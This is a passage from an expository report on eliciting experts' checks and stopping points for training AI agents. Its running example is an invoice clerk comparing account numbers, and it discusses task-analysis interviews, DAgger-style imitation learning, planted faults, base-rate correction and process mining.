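1. **Task diagram.** The expert breaks the task into three to six steps and says which ones demand difficult judgments.
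2. **Knowledge audit.** The interviewer asks for real examples of expertise, such as a time when the expert noticed something that others missed or distrusted the equipment. For each example the interviewer asks which cues mattered and what a less experienced person might have got wrong.
3. **Simulation interview.** The expert works through a challenging scenario, one event at a time, and explains how to assess each event and what to do.
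4. **Cognitive demands table.** The analyst combines the answers from several experts, which also shows where they conflict.

The first part could miss the clerk's check. Comparing two account numbers takes two seconds and no obvious skill, so a clerk asked for the difficult steps might name disputed invoices or foreign currencies, and the interviewer would spend the remaining time on those. For an agent's training data, it seems safer to ask about every step that is hard to undo, however easy it looks. *How well do software assistants for minimally invasive partial nephrectomy* describes another safeguard. The interviewers asked most of the audit questions about each surgical step under discussion, added the optional one about anomalies, and brought a prepared list of decisions that might arise.

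In a think-aloud session, the expert talks while working. This captures passing thoughts that the expert would have forgotten an hour later, and an interviewer needs little training to run it. But experts may not mention steps they do without paying attention, so the clerk might say nothing during the two seconds that matter. The colonoscopy teachers left out more than half of the decision points while thinking aloud, even though they had been told to be thorough.

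In cued recall, the expert works normally and afterwards talks while watching a recording of the work. The interviewer can stop the video at a pause and ask about it. This suits computer work particularly well because the screen recording already exists, but it takes time. Sullivan and colleagues, whose interviewer also worked from videotape, estimate that their analysis took about 30 hours. They cite a figure of 30 to 35 hours of effort for each hour of expertise that trained analysts capture.

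### Fourteen clips of a heart operation

Dias, Zenati and colleagues (2021), in *Dissecting Cardiac Surgery*, used cued recall on a whole team. They filmed one coronary bypass operation in Boston with two cameras and cut the film into 14 clips, one for each main step. Three surgeons, three anaesthesiologists and three perfusionists (who run the heart-lung machine) then watched the clips separately. After each clip, the interviewer asked the experts where they have to make a decision, which communications are critical, what problems may occur, and how they prevent or solve those problems. The interviewer followed up by asking which factors they consider in each decision.

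Just over 16 hours of interviews produced 137 items, made up of 33 decision points, 23 critical communications, 43 pitfalls and 38 strategies. Many of them fit together into a complete check. Before the surgeon inserts the tubes that connect the patient to the heart-lung machine, the patient receives heparin to prevent clotting, and a blood test measures how long clotting takes. The experts listed the decision (what clotting time is acceptable for going ahead) and the pitfall (going ahead before the result is on target). Their strategies included timing the interval between tests and writing the target on a whiteboard. They also said to use the crisis checklist if heparin doesn't work on the patient.

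One strategy was to look at the lungs to confirm that they had stopped moving with the ventilator, a silent check much like the clerk's. Another item was a stopping point before the surgery had properly started, which was whether to cancel the operation if somebody punctures an artery while placing a central line. The film showed one operation, but the questions also brought up things that go wrong in others.

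Dias and colleagues kept every item that anyone mentioned. All nine experts named the decision about when to take the patient off the heart-lung machine, but some items came from only one person, and the researchers acknowledge that the items may not be equally relevant. The experts all worked at one hospital, and the researchers interviewed no nurses. The researchers believe that video helped the experts remember more than an ordinary interview would. This is plausible, but they had no comparison group.

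Harari, Dias and colleagues reanalysed the same interviews in *Misalignment of Cognitive Processes within Cardiac Surgery Teams* and counted how often each profession mentioned each kind of item. The largest gap between surgeons and anaesthesiologists was 12 mentions, for clamping the aorta. A gap like this may only mean that the step is mainly one profession's job, but it is still a good reason to interview more than one profession. For example, the clerk may know how to compare account numbers, while only the purchasing manager knows that a supplier changed banks in March.

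### When surgeons slow down

A stopping point is often less visible than a cancelled operation. Moulton, Regehr and colleagues (2010), in *‘Slowing Down When You Should’*, interviewed 28 surgeons about the moments when they shift from routine work to deliberate effort. Some of these moments are planned, because the surgeon knows before starting that a blood vessel needs care or has seen something odd on a scan. Others are responses to surprises, such as a tumour stuck to its surroundings. The surgeons said that fatigue and confidence affected whether they slowed down.

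*Slowing down to Stay out of Trouble in the Operating Room* (Moulton and Regehr, 2010) also drew on 147 hours of observing five surgeons in 29 operations. Slowing down ranged from stopping the procedure altogether to what the paper calls fine-tuning, in which the surgeon kept operating while attending to some minor event. The paper also describes "drifting", in which the surgeon stayed on automatic when the situation needed more attention, and errors or near misses followed. In a HealthLeaders report on the study, one surgeon recalls, "It was an easy case. We were chatting."

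Fine-tuning and drifting could look the same on a recording because the hands keep moving in both. An interviewer has to ask about planned slowdowns ("Which payments do you already know will need more care?") separately from surprises, because a clerk asked about one may not think to mention the other.

Experts also differ in where they stop. *Surgeons' intraoperative decision making and risk management* reports that risk tolerance was personal and seemed to depend on the surgeon's personality. One clerk might hold any payment with a changed account number, while another might let small ones through. Averaging the two would give a threshold that neither clerk uses, and the employer may want a stricter one than either. To compare surgeons, researchers at the Moulton Lab showed ten of them the same edited videos of gallbladder operations, asked them to think aloud, and searched the transcripts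 for slowing-down moments. Several clerks could likewise think aloud while watching the same recorded payments.

### Questions for the invoice clerk

An interviewer who opens with "Do you check the bank details?" will hear "yes" from careful and careless clerks alike. It is better to begin with open questions and save the specific ones for later. Sitting with the clerk in front of the recording of a recent payment, the interviewer could ask:

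1. "What did you do here, from opening the invoice to closing it?" This gives an unprompted account, which shows what the clerk leaves out.
2. "You paused for two seconds before pressing 'pay'. What were you looking at?" This is the question most likely to bring out the comparison.
3. "What did you need to know before you could press it, and where did you find it?" The answer should name the supplier file.
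4. "What could have been on this screen that would have stopped you?" This asks for the stopping point without suggesting one.
5. "Suppose the last four digits had been different. What would you have done first?" If the clerk would phone the supplier, the follow-up is where the phone number would come from. A number printed on a forged invoice leads to the forger.
6. "What would you need to hear before releasing the payment? What if nobody answered by the end of the day?" A hold needs an end as well as a beginning.
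7. "Has an account number ever differed on a genuine invoice? How did you find out that it was genuine?"
8. "When would you pay without looking?"
9. "What would a new colleague get wrong here?"
10. "How do you know that you've finished?"

The seventh question matters more than it may seem to, because suppliers do change banks, and an agent that rejected every mismatch would block legitimate payments. The clerk can tell a genuine change from a forgery by checking whether the supplier confirmed the new account through a channel the clerk already trusted. The clerk may never have stated that rule, because "the numbers should match" sounds complete until somebody asks about an exception.

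### Reasons that people make up

People asked why they did something usually give a reason, even when they don't know the real one. Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson collected the classic evidence in *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977). In one experiment, shoppers judged four identical pairs of stockings laid out in a row and chose the rightmost almost four times as often as the leftmost. Nobody mentioned position as a reason, and when asked directly, nearly everyone denied that it had influenced them.

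In *Failure to Detect Mismatches Between Intention and Outcome in a Simple Decision Task* (2005), Johansson, Hall and colleagues asked participants to choose the more attractive of two photographed faces, then sometimes secretly handed them the photograph they had rejected and asked why they had chosen it. Participants noticed at most 26 percent of the swaps. In the rest, they explained a choice they hadn't made, sometimes by pointing to features that only the rejected face had.

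The participants choosing stockings or faces had no procedure to follow and little reason to know what had influenced them, whereas the clerk paying invoices has two numbers to compare. K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon argued in *Verbal Reports as Data* (1980) that people report fairly reliably on what they are attending to, and much less reliably when they have to infer why they did something. *Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011), a meta-analysis of 94 studies, found that simply thinking aloud had almost no effect on people's performance, but asking them to explain themselves changed it, mostly for the better. This favours questions such as "What were you looking at?" over "Why did you do that?". It also means that an expert who explains each step during a recorded task may be working more carefully than usual.

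The prompting questions in the cricothyrotomy study may have helped surgeons remember what they do, or helped them work out what a sensible surgeon would do. The rise from 44 to 66 percent fits either explanation. For training an agent, the difference matters less for checks than for thresholds and frequencies. Comparing account numbers catches forgeries even if the clerk who mentions this check rarely does it. But if a clerk claims to compare every digit and looks only at the last four, the developers will misjudge how long a payment takes and which errors get through.

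Developers can test some claims against the recordings. If a clerk describes opening the supplier file before every payment, but the file stays closed in 60 of 200 sessions, the clerk is describing a rule rather than actual practice. Developers can't test the claim about the phone call this way, because the clerk never had to make it in the recordings.

People may also deliberately leave out their mistakes. Li and Zhao point out that staff can be less willing to report failures when the record includes names and dates. For example, a clerk who once paid a forged invoice knows from experience why the check matters, but has a strong reason not to mention it.

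### Do learners benefit?

Instruction based on experts' answers seems to help learners a good deal, which would be unlikely if experts mostly invented those answers. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon (2013), in *Cognitive Task Analysis–Based Training*, combined the available studies and found an average advantage of 0.871 in Hedges's g, which is the difference between two group averages divided by the standard deviation within the groups, with a small correction for sample size. If scores follow a bell curve, the average trainee taught from a cognitive task analysis does better than about 81 percent of the comparison group.

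Campbell and colleagues randomly assigned 26 medical students and surgical residents to learn the cricothyrotomy from either the usual material or material based on interviews with six surgeons. Assessors who did not know which training each person had received then scored them performing the procedure on a model. The interview group averaged 17.75 out of 19 points and the other group 15.14, which works out to a g of about 1.05. The scored steps included several checks, such as testing the tube's cuff beforehand and looking for carbon dioxide afterwards to confirm that air was coming from the lungs. The groups did not differ significantly on a written knowledge test.

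Trainees also rated their own confidence out of 10. The two groups differed most on recognising when not to perform the procedure, at 9.00 against 5.14. This is the closest this evidence comes to stopping points, but it measures confidence rather than behaviour. The table of ratings also lists groups of 10 and 21 people, whereas the trial had groups of 12 and 14.

The performance result has a more serious weakness. The researchers derived the scoring checklist from the same interviews as the teaching material, and the interview group practised with a job aid based on that checklist. Some of the group's advantage may therefore come from having seen the marking scheme. Its instructor was also one of the surgeons interviewed. Feldon and Stowe, in *A Case Study of Instruction from Experts*, identify a related problem across the earlier literature, where studies changed the source of the content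 and the design of the lessons together, so nobody could tell which had helped. Tofel-Grehl and Feldon's average also hides large differences between interview methods and between training settings.

All these learners were people, who can fill gaps in an instruction with common sense. A trainee told to "confirm tube placement" will wonder what to do if the tube is in the wrong place. An agent may not, so its developers need written instructions for when the check fails, even where a human trainee would manage without them.

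### Interviews with help from a language model

Thirty hours of an analyst's time per procedure is a lot for a company with hundreds of procedures. A language model could ask the questions at any hour for very little money, and follow up on each answer. Most work so far has instead used models to structure what experts provide, or to infer knowledge from their behaviour without asking them, and few measurements exist.

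Li and Zhao propose a scheme for turning experts' answers into rules that an AI system can use. The interviewer takes a rule and asks when it holds, then asks for a real case where following it went wrong. Comparing the two cases should reveal the single fact that made the difference. That fact becomes a question to answer before acting in each new case. In the clerk's job, the rule might be "pay approved invoices on the due date". It holds when the account number matches the file, but it failed when a colleague paid a changed account that turned out to be a fraudster's. The deciding question is "Has the supplier confirmed this account on a phone number we already had?" If the agent can't answer it from the records, it has a precise reason to hold the payment and a specific question to ask a person.

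The paper suggests that a language model should propose counterexamples, ask for missing details and turn "it depends" into a question the expert can answer. People should supply the rules and vouch for the incidents, because a model can easily invent a plausible rule that the organisation never had. The paper is conceptual and doesn't test the scheme on real experts.

It does offer a way to judge when to stop collecting cases. If T independent cases in a row reveal no new deciding fact, then with 95 percent confidence the chance that the next case reveals one is at most

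1 − 0.05^(1/T)

For 200 cases this is about 1.5 percent, so something as rare as the clerk's one mismatch in 1,000 could easily be missing. The calculation also assumes that people report their failures, and Li and Zhao warn that a period without reports may simply mean that people have stopped reporting.

In *The Digital Apprentice*, Weber and Taneja (2026) describe a structured onboarding process that their company, Pheo, uses to turn a professional's working materials into written descriptions of the person's method and style. In a pilot with 40 to 60 prompts per condition, a model that could only search the original materials scored 0.717 out of 1. Better ways of selecting and combining its answers raised the score to as much as 0.803, and adding the onboarding material raised it to 0.957.

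However, a second language model did the scoring, on six qualities that the professional had helped define during the same onboarding, so the test and the teaching share a source, as with Campbell's checklist. The pilot covers one body of material and reports no confidence intervals. None of the six qualities measures whether a check from the expert's work was kept, although one concerns staying within safe limits.

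A more useful trial would be easy to set up. Half of a group of clerks would talk to a trained human analyst and half to a language model with the same list of questions. The researchers would count how many checks and failing branches each interviewer obtained, using a reference list drawn from other clerks and past fraud cases. They would also need to count the checks that clerks agreed to only after the interviewer suggested them, since a model trained on many accounts of invoice fraud could easily describe the comparison itself and record the clerk's "yes, of course" as confirmation.

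## Recording what experts do when something goes wrong

The clerk can tell an interviewer what they would do about a wrong account number, but an agent that learns from recordings needs recordings of the clerk doing it. If one invoice in 1,000 is forged, 200 ordinary sessions contain 0.2 forgeries on average. If developers change the account number on one invoice in five, 200 sessions contain 40, as many as they could expect in 40,000 ordinary sessions.

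Besides changing the invoice, developers can make something go wrong by disturbing the expert's actions, letting a half-trained agent make mistakes for the expert to correct, or asking the expert about situations that never happened. These methods produce different failures, and some would never produce a forged invoice.

### Planting the fault

The clerk processes past invoices in a copy of the payment system that sends no money. Some of the invoices now carry a different account number, so the recorder can capture everything the clerk does about a mismatch, from opening the supplier file to phoning the supplier. If an actor answers the phone as the supplier, the recording also shows what the clerk needs to hear before releasing the payment. In some cases the actor should confirm that the supplier really has changed banks, so that the agent doesn't learn to refuse every mismatch.

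Developers can only plant faults that somebody has thought of. They can also accidentally leave clues that give the faults away. If the altered invoices use a slightly different font, an agent may learn to recognise the font instead of comparing the numbers.

One way to choose realistic faults is to collect errors that tools have actually returned. In *Agent-Reflex*, Dong, Yang and colleagues (2026) logged 177,700 replies from software tools that agents had used, 24,510 of them errors. They sorted the errors into eight families and planted them in 557 simulated environments, balancing the families so that rare errors appeared often enough to learn from. No human experts took part. Nine language models attempted the tasks, and another model compared their successes with their failures to work out rules for recovering.

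On customer-service tasks with disturbed tool replies, the trained 8-billion-parameter model scored 38.4 percent, against 14.1 percent for the model it started from. Training also raised the score on undisturbed tasks, from 26.2 to 62.1 percent. With disturbances, the trained model scored 38 percent below its undisturbed score and the original model 46 percent below, so much of the gain came from being better at the tasks in general. Dong and colleagues kept a disturbed task only if a recovery was possible. That makes sense for automatic scoring, but it probably leaves out cases where the agent should give up, such as when a supplier never answers the phone.

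Another option is to put the error in the action itself. In *A History-Aware Visually Grounded Critic for Computer Use Agents*, Lee, Khan and colleagues (2026) took correct steps from existing recordings and used a language model to turn them into plausible mistakes of 12 types, such as clicking just beside a button or misjudging whether the task was finished. They used 32,000 analyses of correct and incorrect steps, plus 20,000 examples of tracking progress, to train a critic that inspects each action before the agent carries it out. Checking first suits payments, which are hard to undo. With the critic, the average success rate of an agent based on Gemini-3-Flash rose from 41.4 to 50.4 percent across web, phone and Windows tasks. None of the earlier methods that Lee and colleagues tested raised that agent's average, and one critic lowered it to 36.1 percent.

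But the critic learns what counts as correct from the original recordings. If all 200 payments were genuine, "pay" was always the correct action, and altering the clerk's clicks adds no example where paying would be wrong.

### Disturbing the expert's actions

Robotics researchers had a related problem well before computer-use agents existed. A robot that copies an expert makes small errors, drifts into positions the expert never visited, and has no example of how to get back. In *DART*, Laskey, Lee and colleagues (2017) added random noise to the expert's commands during the demonstration. The robot went slightly off course and the expert had to bring it back, so the recordings included corrections.

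The noise should resemble the mistakes that the trained robot will make, which nobody knows until they have trained it. DART therefore starts with a few demonstrations, trains a provisional policy, and measures how its commands differ from the expert's:

Σ = E[(π_learner(s) − π_expert(s)) (π_learner(s) − π_expert(s))ᵀ]

The next demonstrations use noise with covariance Σ, scaled to the error the developers expect from the final robot. For discrete actions such as clicks, Laskey and colleagues derive a simpler rule, in which the software replaces the expert's action with a random one at the same rate as the learner and the expert disagree.

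Four people used DART to teach a robot to push groceries aside and reach a bottle of mustard. The trained robots succeeded 79 percent of the time, compared with 49 percent after the same number of demonstrations without added noise. Doubling the noise setting lowered the success rate to 72 percent, perhaps because the robot had become too hard to control. The theory behind DART assumes that noise doesn't change how the expert behaves, and Laskey and colleagues acknowledge that this may not hold for people.

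In the clerk's case, the software might swap two digits after the clerk types the account number. If the clerk notices and corrects them, the recording shows that the clerk rereads the form, a check that wasn't visible until then. But noise in the clerk's typing can't produce a forged invoice, because the forgery is in the document itself.

### Letting the learner make the mistakes

DAgger, short for "dataset aggregation", gets its mistakes from the learner itself. Ross, Gordon and Bagnell (2010), in *A Reduction of Imitation Learning and Structured Prediction to No-Regret Online Learning*, describe a loop that in its simplest form works like this:

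1. Record the expert doing the task, and put the recordings in a dataset D.
2. Train a policy π on D to predict the expert's actions.
3. Let π do the task, and save every state s that it reaches.
4. Ask the expert what they would do in each of those states, and add each pair (s, expert's action) to D.
5. Go back to step 2. After N rounds, keep the policy that does best on separate test runs.

The loop addresses the way errors build up. Suppose a policy makes a mistake in a fraction ε of the states the expert visits. Over a task of T steps, it can make up to T²ε mistakes on average, because one mistake can lead it into a series of unfamiliar states. For a 20-step payment and an error rate of 1 percent, that is up to 4 mistakes. If the policy instead errs 1 percent of the time in the states it reaches itself, the average is Tε, or 0.2. DAgger trains on those states, but its guarantee still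 depends on some policy being able to match the expert in them, as the survey *Physical AI* (2026) points out.

Ross and colleagues tested the loop on two video games. In a kart race, training on more laps by a human expert did not reduce falls, because the laps were nearly all alike. After 15 rounds of DAgger, the kart stopped falling off the track. In a Mario game, the expert, a planning program, always jumped well before reaching an obstacle. The player trained only on its demonstrations often got stuck against an obstacle, a position the expert had never been in.

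A clerk who always opens the supplier file before filling in the form likewise never shows what to do when the form is complete but the file is unopened. DAgger would let the agent reach that state and ask the clerk what to do next. The clerk could then answer "open the supplier file", and the check would become part of the data. If both account numbers were already on the screen, the clerk might glance at them and answer "pay", and the comparison would go unrecorded. DAgger also wouldn't produce a forged invoice, so somebody would have to plant one, because the agent's mistakes don't change what the supplier sent.

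Answering for every state takes a lot of the expert's time. *Physical AI* describes a later version, ThriftyDAgger, that requests the expert's input only when the situation looks unfamiliar or the robot seems unlikely to finish the task. A well-forged invoice looks ordinary, so it might meet neither condition.

### What a takeover says about a stopping point

People also find it hard to say what they would do when they are not in control. They rely on seeing the effects of their actions, and they may start to overcorrect when control switches back and forth. *HG-DAgger* (Kelly, Sidrane and colleagues, 2018) therefore let the expert watch the learner drive, take over whenever the situation looked unsafe, and return control after bringing the car back to safety. Only the expert's actions during takeovers went into the dataset. On a simulated road with stationary cars, this method learned faster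 and more steadily than DAgger or behavioural cloning.

A takeover is valuable evidence of a stopping point. It shows roughly when the expert lost confidence in the agent and what the expert did next, but not why the expert lost confidence. Suppose the clerk takes over as the agent is about to pay an unusually large invoice that is due today and has a new account number. The recording looks the same whether the clerk was worried by the amount, the due date or the account number. The reason may not even be on the screen, if the clerk remembers something the supplier said on the phone.

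Kelly and colleagues also logged the learner's "doubt" at each takeover. They used several neural networks as the learner and measured doubt by how much the networks' proposed actions differed. They then used the average doubt over the last quarter of the takeovers as a threshold for judging where the trained policy was likely to be unsafe. Doubt is useful for predicting failures, but it measures disagreement among the networks, not the clerk's reason for taking over.

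The timing of a takeover is only approximate, because people take a moment to react. If the clerk doesn't take over, either nothing was wrong or the clerk missed it. Kelly and colleagues warn that the method doesn't suit tasks where the expert can't recognise and respond to danger quickly. A script that pays an invoice in a fraction of a second would have to pause first to give the clerk time to step in.

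To find out why the clerk took over, developers can ask the clerk immediately afterwards or repeat the case with different facts. Each of the three suspicious facts above can be present or absent, which gives eight combinations. If the clerk takes over in exactly the four that have a new account number, the account number is very probably the reason.

### Asking about situations that never happened

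When a situation is too dangerous or expensive to stage, people can judge an imagined version instead. *Learning Human Objectives by Evaluating Hypothetical Behavior* (Reddy, Dragan and colleagues, 2019) introduced a method for this called ReQueST. It first learns a model of how the environment responds to actions, then uses the model to generate sequences of events. A person labels each step as good, neutral or unsafe. A second model learns to predict these labels, and the agent uses those predictions to plan actions that should score well.

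ReQueST chooses each sequence τ by maximising

J(τ) + λ log p(τ)

where J measures how useful the question is, p measures how plausible the sequence is, and λ sets the balance between them. It uses four versions of J. These favour sequences on which several copies of the label model disagree, sequences predicted to be very good, sequences predicted to be very bad, and sequences unlike any that the person has already judged. The "very good" ones are useful because they expose bad behaviour that the model has mistaken for good.

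In one test, the agent trained far from a trap and then started right next to it. With ReQueST it never entered the trap, while agents that learned only from real experience failed 75 percent of the time. A program supplied the labels in that test. Rahtz, Varma and colleagues (2022), in *Safe Deep RL in 3D Environments using Human Feedback*, later used real people to train an agent that collected apples near a cliff edge. The people spent 160 hours exploring the environment safely and 10 hours giving feedback. Training involved 3 to 20 times fewer falls than ordinary trial-and-error learning, and most of those falls were mistakes by the people exploring.

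The clerk could judge dozens of mocked-up payment screens in an hour. If two screens differ only in the account number, the clerk's judgments would show whether the number matters, even if the clerk couldn't explain why. However, labelling a screen "unsafe" doesn't show the agent that it should phone the supplier, or which number to use. Rahtz and colleagues also assume that people can recognise an unsafe situation when they see one. A model trained on 200 matching payments is unlikely to generate a mismatch, so a person would probably have to write the forgeries.

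### Recent results from training on recovery

Ordinary demonstrations contain few recoveries. *RaC* (Hu, Wu and colleagues, 2025) found at least one recovery in only 3.68 percent of episodes in a sample of DROID, a large collection of robot recordings. In the paper's method, the operator takes over when a robot is about to fail, moves it back to a familiar position, completes the step from there, and ends the recording. Moving back is usually easier to learn than finishing from an awkward position, and it allows another attempt. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance that all n attempts fail is (1 − p)ⁿ.

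A robot trained this way on 5 hours of data hung up a shirt in 78.3 percent of 60 trials. An earlier system needed about 89 hours of demonstrations to reach 75 percent on a similar task. With so few trials, the difference in success rate could easily be due to chance, but the reduction in data is too large to dismiss. The clerk can't keep retrying a payment, so the equivalent is to go back to the supplier file before pressing "pay". The recording should continue until the supplier has answered.

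It also matters whose mistakes the examples show. In *Recovering Policy-Induced Errors*, Bu, Liu and colleagues (2026) trained a computer-use agent on 100,000 steps from AgentNet, the human dataset built with OpenCUA. Without any examples of people noticing and correcting mistakes, the agent completed 15.3 percent of the desktop tasks in the OSWorld benchmark. Replacing a tenth of the data with such examples raised this to 16.1 percent, while using examples of agents recovering from their own mistakes raised it to 18.8 percent. People's mistakes in the recordings were often simple slips that they could see at once, whereas agents more often misjudged their plan or progress and could only discover the problem several steps later. Similarly, when Dong and colleagues tried removing each of three kinds of recovery example, performance fell most without those that continued from an agent's first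 error.

Hu and colleagues avoided asking operators to stage failures because invented failures may not resemble the robot's real ones. This is a good argument against staging an agent's own mistakes, but a weaker one against planting forged invoices, because a fraudster's choice of account number doesn't depend on the agent's training.

Recovery also gets harder as more steps follow a mistake. Bu and colleagues' larger model, trained on 800,000 steps, completed 49.7 percent of tasks when it took over immediately after a mistake, but 33.2 percent when it took over five steps later. An agent would therefore do better to check before paying than to rely on noticing the problem afterwards.

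### One fault in five, or one in a thousand

Planting a fault in 20 percent of the training cases makes faults look far more common than they are. Suppose an odd greeting appears in the emails that accompany 40 percent of forged invoices and 10 percent of genuine ones. By Bayes' rule,

odds of forgery after seeing the greeting = odds before × (0.4 / 0.1)

The greeting multiplies the odds of forgery by four. In training, it raises them from 20 to 80 to even, a 50 percent chance. In real work, where one payment in 1,000 is forged, it raises them from 1/999 to 4/999, a chance of about 0.4 percent. An agent that held every payment with such a greeting would hold about 100 in 1,000, and only one hold in 250 would be a forgery.

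Developers can correct for this after training by dividing the agent's estimated odds of a fault by about 250, the ratio of 1/4 to 1/999. They could instead weight each faulty case by 0.005 and each ordinary case by about 1.25 during training. Correcting after training seems better, because the weights make the faults barely affect the loss again, which is the problem that planting them was meant to solve. But an agent that outputs only actions gives no odds to correct, so developers would need to adjust its probability of choosing "hold" or train a separate estimator.

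Either correction requires planted faults that resemble real ones and an estimate of the real fault rate, which is hard to measure when faults are rare. If 200 invoices contain no forgeries, the true rate could still be as high as 1.5 percent, at 95 percent confidence. At that rate, the odd greeting would indicate a nearly 6 percent chance of forgery.

If the agent can see that the account numbers differ, phoning the supplier is the right response however often this happens, so that check needs no correcting. Problems arise when the evidence is ambiguous or hidden. If the supplier file is on a second monitor that nobody records, for example, an agent trained on recordings in which 20 percent of payments have planted faults learns to hold one payment in five at random.

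The agent should also consider how much work or harm a response could cause. A 0.4 percent chance of forgery easily justifies opening the supplier file, which is probably worthwhile even at a chance of one in 1,000, but it doesn't justify rejecting the invoice. A corrected agent should therefore still open the file often but reject invoices much less often than it did in training.

Bu and colleagues' results suggest that too much recovery data can hurt performance. Their agent completed the most tasks, 21.4 percent, when 10 percent of its training steps involved noticing or correcting an error. When 30 percent did, it completed 14.8 percent, fewer than with no such steps. They attribute the drop to ineffective reflection, but the total amount of data stayed the same, so the agent also had fewer examples of ordinary work.

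### When people know that a fault is coming

A clerk who expects forgeries will probably look harder for them. *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner, 2005) supports this. People searching for tools in cluttered pictures missed 7 percent of the tools when half of the pictures contained one, but 30 percent when only one picture in 100 did.

Casner, Geven and Williams (2013), in *The Effectiveness of Airline Pilot Training for Abnormal Events*, tested 18 airline pilots on the same emergencies, presented both as they usually are in training and unexpectedly. The pilots responded appropriately and much alike to the usual presentation, but their responses to the unexpected one were less appropriate and varied a good deal between pilots. The researchers suggest that predictable training gives pilots plenty of practice in responding to emergencies but little in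 recognising them.

This is less of a problem for teaching an agent than for measuring the clerk, because an alert clerk makes more of the checks that developers want the agent to learn. But the clerk's threshold for holding an invoice may also drop. A clerk who has found three forgeries that morning may hold an invoice over an odd greeting they would normally ignore, and the agent would copy that decision.

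Airports partly solve this problem by projecting images of weapons into the X-ray pictures of real bags, so that screeners get occasional tests during ordinary work. A company could tell its clerks that a few invoices over the coming months will be tests, and use software to stop those payments before they reach the bank. With one test in every 100 invoices, a clerk who handles 50 a day would see a test every two days on average, so recording 40 tests would take about 80 working days. Faults would still be ten times as common as in real work, but much rarer than one in five.

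## Finding missing steps and decision rules in event logs

Recording how clerks handle planted forgeries takes weeks of their time, but their employer probably already has years of event logs. If the company pays 50,000 invoices a year and one in 1,000 has a fraudster's account number, a year's log covers about 50 real mismatches and at least some of what the clerks did about them. These logs leave out a lot, but analysts can recover part of it with process mining, a family of methods that build and test models of a procedure from event logs.

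Suppose the payment system logs four kinds of step: registering an invoice, phoning the supplier to confirm its bank details, approving the invoice, and paying it. Eight cases look like this:

| Invoice | Amount | Supplier | Recorded steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4411 | £300 | known | register, approve, pay |
| 4412 | £900 | new | register, phone, approve, pay |
| 4413 | £1,200 | known | register, approve, pay |
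| 4414 | £700 | new | register, phone, approve, pay |
| 4415 | £250 | new | register, approve, pay |
| 4416 | £5,000 | new | register, phone, approve, pay |
| 4417 | £450 | known | register, pay |
| 4418 | £2,000 | known | register, approve, pay |

In all eight cases the clerk also compared the account numbers by eye and found that they matched, but the log has no row for the comparison.

### Steps that some cases skip

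A discovery algorithm turns the log into a model, often a Petri net, a diagram where a token moves from place to place as steps occur. One widely used algorithm, the inductive miner, first finds which steps directly follow each other. The order never varies in this log, so the algorithm cuts every case into four parts, for registering, phoning, approving and paying. The phoning part is empty in five cases and the approving part in one. Wherever a part is sometimes empty, the algorithm adds a silent transition, a bypass that moves the token forward without matching any row in the log. Rozinat and van der Aalst call these transitions invisible activities in *Decision Mining in Business Processes*.

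A silent transition means only that some cases went straight from one recorded step to a later one. It does not represent an unrecorded check. The model has no transition of any kind for the clerk's comparison, because it fits all eight cases without one.

The algorithm adds the same bypass for the missing phone calls, which may be company policy, and for the missing approval, which probably isn't. Some versions let the analyst ignore gaps that occur in less than a chosen percentage of cases. If the limit is 20 percent, approval (absent from 12.5 percent) becomes compulsory in the model and invoice 4417 becomes a deviation. If the limit is 10 percent, the model includes skipping approval as part of the normal procedure, and an agent that followed the model could skip it too.

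### When does the clerk phone?

Decision mining looks for the condition that determines which path a case takes at a branch. In Rozinat and van der Aalst's example, an insurer registers a claim and then either does a full check or checks only the policy. The method puts each past claim in a row of a table, with columns for the facts recorded before the branch and the path taken as the outcome to predict. A decision tree, which sorts the rows by one question at a time, then shows that the insurer did the full check only if the claim was above 500 and the policy type was "normal".

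For the eight invoices, a decision tree would first split on whether the supplier is new, because the clerk never phoned a known one. It would then split the four new suppliers by amount. The resulting rule is to phone if the supplier is new and the amount exceeds a limit, which could be anything from £250 to just under £700. More cases in that range would narrow it down. An interviewer could also ask the clerk about the limit, which the clerk might never have thought to mention.

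However, the method has trouble with skipped steps. Rozinat and van der Aalst's software infers which branch a case took from the next recorded step. If the clerk skips the call, the next recorded step is approval. Because approval also follows a call, the software drops the skipping branch from the analysis. The researchers point out that a way to specify that a step did not occur would solve this. In the clerk's log, the software would need to recognise an approval with no call before it.

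Finding the comparison of account numbers is harder, even in a log with 50 mismatches. An ordinary decision tree tests one column against a fixed value, so it can't test whether two columns are equal. The holds look random until somebody adds a column that shows whether the account numbers match. A tree could then quickly find that clerks hold mismatched invoices. Decision mining is therefore better at confirming a suspected check than at discovering one.

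### Rules that hold because nothing happened

Analysts can also describe a procedure by separate rules instead of one complete model. In a rule language called Declare, a precedence rule forbids one step until another has happened, such as "no payment without earlier approval". A response rule requires one step to follow another eventually, such as "every hold leads to a phone call". In the notation that Maggi, Montali and colleagues (2016), in *Semantical Vacuity Detection in Declarative Process Mining*, use, that is

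□(hold → ◇phone)

where □ means "always" and ◇ means "eventually".

Seven of the eight invoices satisfy the precedence rule, and invoice 4417 breaks it. All eight satisfy both the response rule and the rule "every hold leads to a payment", because nobody held an invoice. Logicians call this vacuous satisfaction. Although the log fits both rules about holds, an agent would handle a forged invoice very differently depending on which one it followed.

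The obvious remedy is to count a case only if it contains the rule's trigger, here a hold. Maggi and colleagues show that an earlier method for deriving such conditions automatically can give different results for two formulas with the same meaning. Their own method turns the rule into a small state machine and replays each case through it. After every event, the software records whether the case satisfies the rule, whether that status is final, and which steps the rule still permits. An event is relevant if it changes any of these, and a case without relevant events satisfies the rule vacuously. For the rule "every hold leads to a phone call", registering, approving and paying are irrelevant, but a hold would be relevant because it would temporarily violate the rule, until the clerk phoned.

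A real log can yield many rules that hold only because no case triggers them. Maggi and colleagues searched a log from a 2013 process mining competition for rules in which one sequence of steps must follow another. For the longest version, with three steps leading to two, 1,272 rules held throughout the log without ever being triggered. An agent trained on every rule that fits such a log would receive many instructions that no recorded case supports.

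But a filter can also remove useful rules. In a log of traffic fines, about 53 percent of cases triggered certain rules about adding a penalty, and none broke them. A filter that required a trigger in every case would have removed these rules. Holds are much rarer than penalties, with perhaps 50 in the company's 50,000 payments. A miner that ranks rules by how many cases trigger them would put "every hold leads to a phone call" near the bottom, although that rule is among the most important for an agent to learn.

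### Comparing the log with written controls

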